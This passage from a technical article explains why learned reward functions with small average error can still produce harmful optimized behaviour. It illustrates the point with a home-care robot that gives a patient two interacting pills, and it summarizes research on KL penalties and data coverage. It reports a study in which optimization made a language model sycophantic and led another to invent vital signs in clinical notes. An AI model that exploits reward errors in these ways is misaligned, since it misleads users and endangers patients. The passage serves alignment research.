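Zolfimoselo and colleagues therefore measure only how much visits more than m steps ago can reduce the value of a current visit. They call this the pre-window curvature, c_m. In their example, a road's value drops to zero when a drone monitors it and then recovers. After ℓ steps it has regained a fraction 1 − e^(−βℓ) of its full value, where β sets the speed of recovery, so c_m is e^(−β(m+1)). With β = 0.4, it is 0.67 if the agents remember nothing and 0.20 if they remember three steps.

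The agents then maximize a sum in which each step's reward depends on the current positions and the last m steps. A single agent gets at least a fraction 1 − c_m of the best possible value, which is 33% with no remembered steps and 80% with three. The same guarantee holds for a team that plans jointly, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of drones. Zolfimoselo and colleagues plan for one drone at a time, treating the earlier drones' policies as fixed. This guarantees at least a fraction (1 − c_m)/(2 − c_m) of the best possible value, or 44% with three remembered steps, minus an allowance for sampling error.

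Even with perfect memory, planning one drone at a time guarantees only half of the best achievable value. Suppose one drone can reach either of two equally valuable roads and another can reach only one of them. If the first drone plans first and picks the only road the second can reach, the team monitors one road instead of two.

In simulations on a 20-by-20 grid, remembering recent steps helped most when roads recovered slowly. Zolfimoselo and colleagues also compared their method, which plans for one drone at a time, with the learning algorithm of Prajapat and colleagues, which optimizes policies for the whole team. With equal computing time, the two did about equally well for up to six drones, and planning one drone at a time did better for ten or more. With twenty times as much computing time, the learning algorithm did up to 6% better for teams of up to 15 drones but still did worse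 for 30.

Each drone in these simulations moves independently, and the planner is given a correct model of the drones' movement and the value of every set of visits. The guarantees also cover only substitutes. If a load needs four drones to lift it, three accomplish nothing, and planning for one drone at a time may send none of them.

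## Why a small average error does not guarantee good behavior

The bounds in the previous section depend on the sum's largest error or on its curvature. A designer who learns a reward from data usually measures the average error on trajectories that people have already judged. This average can be small even when the sum is far off on the trajectories an agent picks, because the agent looks for those with the highest sum, and the sum often overestimates their value.

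### Two pills

Suppose a home-care robot decides every afternoon whether to give a patient a painkiller and every night whether to give a sleeping pill. Either pill alone improves the day by 1. Together they leave the patient confused and likely to fall, which makes the day worse by 3. In the robot's training records, each pill is given on one day in ten, independently of the other.

| Pills given | Share of days | True value | Sum, with 1 per pill |
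|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0 | 0 |
| Painkiller only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Sleeping pill only | 9% | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1% | −3 | 2 |

The sum is exactly right on 99% of days and off by 5 on the rest, so its average error is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05. No other sum has a lower average error. Because the interaction between the pills is −5, any sum's absolute errors on the four kinds of days must add up to at least 5, and the average error is smallest when all of that error falls on the rarest kind. The sum also ranks two randomly chosen days correctly at least 98% of the time.

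But the robot can give both pills every day, and that plan has the highest sum. The patient then gets −3 a day instead of 1, so an average error of 0.05 has led to a loss of 4 a day.

### When a low average error is enough

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies this gap for learned rewards in general. It measures error as the average difference between the learned and true rewards of a step, divided by the range of true rewards. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. For a given error level and regret limit, the paper calls a distribution of training data safe if every learned reward within that error level leads to a policy within the regret limit.

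They show that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data give every possible step some probability. If the average error is ε, a step that makes up a share p of the data can't be wrong by more than ε/p, so lowering ε eventually makes every step accurate. In the pill example, if we treat a whole day as one step, the limit is 0.05/0.01 = 5, which equals the error on days with both pills.

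The required error can be tiny, however. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives a sufficient condition:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × p_min × L

Here γ is the discount factor, L is the regret limit and p_min is the rarest step's share of the data. The range of returns is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the range of rewards, so the right-hand side is at most 0.71 × p_min × L. With a million possible steps, p_min is at most one millionth. To guarantee regret below 10%, the average error would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reward range. A better proof could relax this condition by at most a factor of √2.

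The negative result starts from a fixed error level ε. If the steps of a high-regret policy together make up less than a share ε of the data, a learned reward could match the truth everywhere else and give those steps the highest possible reward. Its average error would stay below ε, yet the bad policy would be optimal under it. The pill example meets this condition because days with both pills make up 0.01 of the data, which is less than the average error of 0.0125, measured as a share of the range of true values (4).

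Choosing the data more carefully may not help. Suppose 100 bad policies have no steps in common. Their shares of the data add up to at most 100%, so at least one has a share of 1% or less. Every data distribution is therefore unsafe at an error level of 1%. Fluri and his coauthors think this may be true of chatbots, because a chatbot can give a harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. A reward model that wrongly favors one rare style will still have a low training error.

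These are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if there is a single bad reward, however unlikely training is to learn it, and Fluri does not say how often such rewards cause failures in practice. In the pill example, though, the failure does not require bad luck, because the harmful sum fits the data best.

Fluri and colleagues assume that a true per-step reward exists, so their step-by-step theorems don't directly cover a person whose values contain interactions. But they also analyze tasks in which the agent acts only once, such as a language model giving a complete answer. If we treat a whole trajectory as one such action, its true value can include any interaction.

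### Staying close to familiar behavior

Designers often add regularization, a penalty for departing from a reference policy. The usual penalty for language models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the agent favors options that the reference policy rarely chooses. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies each option's original probability by e^(βS), where S is its summed reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher β means a weaker penalty. If the reference policy gives pills as often as the records do, the results are as follows:

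| β | Chance of both pills | Expected sum | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 74% | 1.72 | −1.97 |

A little optimization helps, because the robot more often gives one pill where it would have given none. With more optimization, the sum of rewards keeps rising while the true value falls.

Fluri and colleagues find that regularization does not solve the basic problem. A low enough error guarantees that the new policy improves on the reference policy, unless the reference policy was already the best choice under the penalty. But for any fixed error level and penalty strength, the data are unsafe if they rarely include the steps of a worst possible policy. The same holds for reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty if, for every prompt, some bad answer is unlikely enough under the reference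 policy.

The penalty is too weak because it grows only logarithmically as the chosen option gets rarer, while the possible error grows much faster. Always choosing an option that originally had probability p incurs a penalty of log(1/p)/β, but an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on that option. For a one-in-a-million option, the penalty is only 13.8/β, while the error can be a million times ε.

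Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, measured this effect in a trivia task. A user voiced belief in a wrong answer, and a language model chose between that answer and the correct one. The model initially chose wrongly on 3.1% of questions. Optimizing it for an AI judge that rewarded agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. The researchers also tried correcting the judge with 256 true labels before optimizing. When they labeled the model's ordinary answers, 97% of which were already correct, the error rate stayed above 33%. When they instead labeled answers drawn from a distribution that gave extra weight to answers an optimized model might favor, the rate fell to 2.1%.

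Their theory explains the difference. Regret is at most the product of β/2, the variance of the judge's remaining error on the labeled distribution, and a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio of how often an optimized model might produce an output to how often that output appears in the labeled distribution.

In the trivia task, each label corrected the judge on only one answer, which makes labels on ordinary answers look especially weak. In a second experiment, the judge could generalize from the labels. A language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labeled clinical notes, and the researchers then trained a note-writing model against the new judge. When the eight notes were ordinary, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, compared with 1.0% when the eight came from the special distribution. The labels came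 from another language model, not from physicians.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for more optimism. Many agents learn by gradient updates in which an output's influence is proportional to its current probability, so errors on outputs that are very unlikely at the start have little effect on training. Underrating a mediocre output can even help, by keeping training from getting stuck on it. This is compatible with the result of Fluri and colleagues, who assume that the agent finds the policy with the highest learned reward.

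But this protection weakens with longer training. In Shang and colleagues' theorem, the initial probability of the output must shrink exponentially with the length of training for the protection to hold. The protection also does little to keep a rare combination of common steps rare. The pill robot learns from single-pill days that each pill earns a reward, so it gives each pill more often. Days with both pills then become common, even if the robot had hardly ever given both on the same day.

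### Errors that more data does not remove

With 100 days of records, there is a 37% chance that no day includes both the painkiller and the sleeping pill. Any model fitted to those records would then miss the danger of combining them, which is sampling error. With 10,000 days, about 100 include both pills, so a model whose rewards can depend on the afternoon's pill can learn to give −4 to a sleeping pill after a painkiller and 1 to a sleeping pill otherwise. If the per-step rewards can't depend on the afternoon's pill, their sum will still have model error, however many days of records the designer adds.

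Fitting the sum by least squares, which penalizes large errors more heavily, doesn't solve the problem either. With unlimited records, the fit assigns each pill a reward of 0.5, and the robot still gives both pills.

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two kinds of error in a formula. For least squares, the average squared error under new conditions is at most on the order of

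C × ε² + C × log(N)/n

Here n is the number of training examples, N is the number of candidate models and ε is the largest error of the best candidate. C is the largest factor by which a situation can become more common than it was in the training data. The first term is model error and the second is sampling error, and only the sampling error shrinks as n grows.

C multiplies the model error because least squares can pick the wrong model. Suppose one model is off by 0.05 everywhere, and another is exact on 99% of the data but off by slightly less than 0.5 on the rest. The second has a slightly lower average squared error, so least squares chooses it. An agent that then spends all its time in that 1% encounters a squared error almost 100 times the first model's.

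Amortila and colleagues propose a method that avoids this by comparing two candidates only on examples where their predictions differ substantially. The method removes C from the first term but leaves ε². For the pills, no sum can have a largest error below 5/4 = 1.25. A sum with that largest error leads the robot to give neither pill, which loses 1 a day instead of 4.

Refitting the reward as the agent's behavior changes can help too. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model trained on the starting policy's outputs is the best fit only for those outputs, so training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Their method gives more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's outputs and refits the model without new labels. On a summarization task, it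 raised a small model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as measured by a larger reward model used in place of human judges. Reweighting accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate run, the full method raised the rate from 59.6% to 71.7%, but measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy alone raised it to 67.5%.

Whether refitting works for the pills depends on how often the robot is giving each one at the time. If it gives the painkiller on 90% of days and the sleeping pill on 10%, least squares assigns 0.5 to the painkiller and −3.5 to the sleeping pill. The robot then gives only the painkiller, which is one of the two best plans, even though this sum is badly wrong about some kinds of days. If it gives each pill on half of all days, least squares assigns −1.5 to both, and the robot then gives neither.

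### Covering steps and covering combinations

Good data coverage can mean that the data include every useful step, or that they include every useful combination of steps. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, show that the first is enough when value is a sum. In their setting, an agent learns from n recorded trajectories of H steps, each with a single overall score. The regret of their method is on the order of

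H² × √(C/n)

C here is the largest ratio, across all steps, of how often the best policy takes a step to how often the data include it. If the best policy gives a painkiller every day and the records show one on 10% of days, C is at least 10. Doubling C doubles the number of trajectories needed for the same regret, and doubling the trajectory length multiplies that number by 16. Ren and Xie prove that no method can do substantially better. When people compare pairs of trajectories instead of scoring them, the main term is the same apart from factors that depend on how people choose.

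This result assumes that the overall score is on average a sum of per-step rewards and that the program's candidates include the right ones. Ren and Xie also consider a task that succeeds only if every step does. Suppose each step has one right action and one wrong one, and the data come from random choices. The best policy takes each right action twice as often as it appears in the data, so C is only 2. But a random trajectory succeeds with probability 1/2^H, and a failure gives almost no information about which steps went wrong. For a task with 20 steps, guaranteeing an expected regret below 1/8 takes at least 262,144 trajectories.

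The pill example shows the same difference on a small scale. A robot that gives both pills every day gives each one 10 times as often as it was given in the records, but gives the two together 100 times as often. With more such steps, the ratio for the whole combination grows exponentially, while the ratio for each step stays at 10. Some interactions are easier to learn. Ren and Xie also identify rules for combining steps under which the required data grow only moderately with the number of steps, provided that the designer knows the rule and that changes in the step rewards remain visible in the overall score.

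### When the average person is not the user

A sum of per-step rewards can match a group's average judgments exactly without matching those of anyone in the group. An agent that follows such a sum can leave its user worse off than if it did nothing. Suppose an assistant schedules up to two physiotherapy sessions a day. One patient benefits from the first session but finds the second exhausting, while another improves only if he does both.

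| Sessions | First patient | Second patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Two | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A reward of 0.6 per session fits the averages exactly. If each session also takes time and effort worth 0.5, the summed net reward is highest for two sessions, at 0.2. A clinic that has to fund one schedule for everybody should choose two, because one session has an average net value of only 0.1. But an assistant serving the first patient would make a bad mistake by recommending two. Two sessions have a net value of −0.1 for her, which is worse than none, while one session would have given her 0.7.

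The student experiment described earlier suggests that designers should take this possibility seriously, since the group looked additive but many individuals did not. Asking more people the same questions won't reveal the problem, because it only makes the estimate of the average more precise.

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate the effect of such a mismatch. In each of K episodes, M raters compare the agent's trajectory with one from a reference policy. Each rater's probability of preferring the agent's trajectory may differ from that of an ideal judge, but these differences add up to at most ω over all the episodes. If the agent already knows how its environment works, their algorithm's total regret is on the order of

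√(K/M) + ω

Regret here is the shortfall in the probability that the ideal judge prefers the agent's trajectory. More raters reduce the first term but not the second, which no algorithm can avoid in the worst case. Ignoring the mismatch can raise regret to the order of ω√K, where K is the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, four raters and an ω of 20, regret is 50 + 20 = 70 for the algorithm that accounts for the mismatch and 2,000 for a method that treats the ratings as unbiased, leaving out constants. With 100 raters, the 70 falls to 30.

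Shi and colleagues treat disagreement as imperfect feedback about a single objective. For a personal assistant, the ideal judge can be the user, and the raters can be everyone else. If the raters' choice probabilities keep differing from hers by 5 percentage points, the cumulative mismatch ω reaches 500 after 10,000 episodes and keeps growing, so the guarantee does not ensure that the average loss per episode falls to zero. Her own answers don't have this mismatch, but she can give only a few, so relying on them increases sampling error. A sensible compromise is to start from the group's reward and ask her about the choices where an interaction would change the plan, such as whether she would rather have one session or two.

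### What to measure

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the relevant measure of a learned reward is the true value of the policy it produces, not just its prediction error on reference data. To estimate that value, a designer can train the agent, sample its trajectories and ask people to judge them. For the pill robot, a single day would expose the problem. Detecting rarer failures requires judging more trajectories. If people find no serious error in 300 independent trajectories, the designer can be 95% confident that such errors occur in less than 1% of trajectories. Retraining changes the policy, so the designer needs a new sample after each retraining.

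An accurate score for the agent's own behavior isn't enough, because the sum may underrate a better policy. As the previous section explained, underrating the best policy adds to the possible loss just as overrating the chosen one does. Nobody knows the best policy in advance, but people can judge strong alternatives, such as plans by human experts or by agents trained with a reward that includes memory.

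The largest error on any trajectory the agent can reach limits both kinds of error. If the pill dispenser locks after releasing one pill, the robot can't produce a day with both pills, and the sum is exact on every remaining day. When there are too many trajectories to check, a designer can train agents on several versions of the sum and have people judge the highest-scoring trajectories. The largest error is at least as big as the worst one found this way, and may be bigger.

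The designer should also check whether the sum ranks the top few policies in the same order as people do. Accuracy on ordinary pairs is weak evidence of this, as the pill robot's 98% shows. Shang and colleagues tested versions of ranking accuracy that account for how much each mistake would harm training. These usually predicted a language model's performance after training better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak. People should also say how much better one option is than another, because some ranking mistakes matter much more than others. Swapping two plans whose true values differ by 0.01 loses only 0.01, while ranking both pills above one loses 4.
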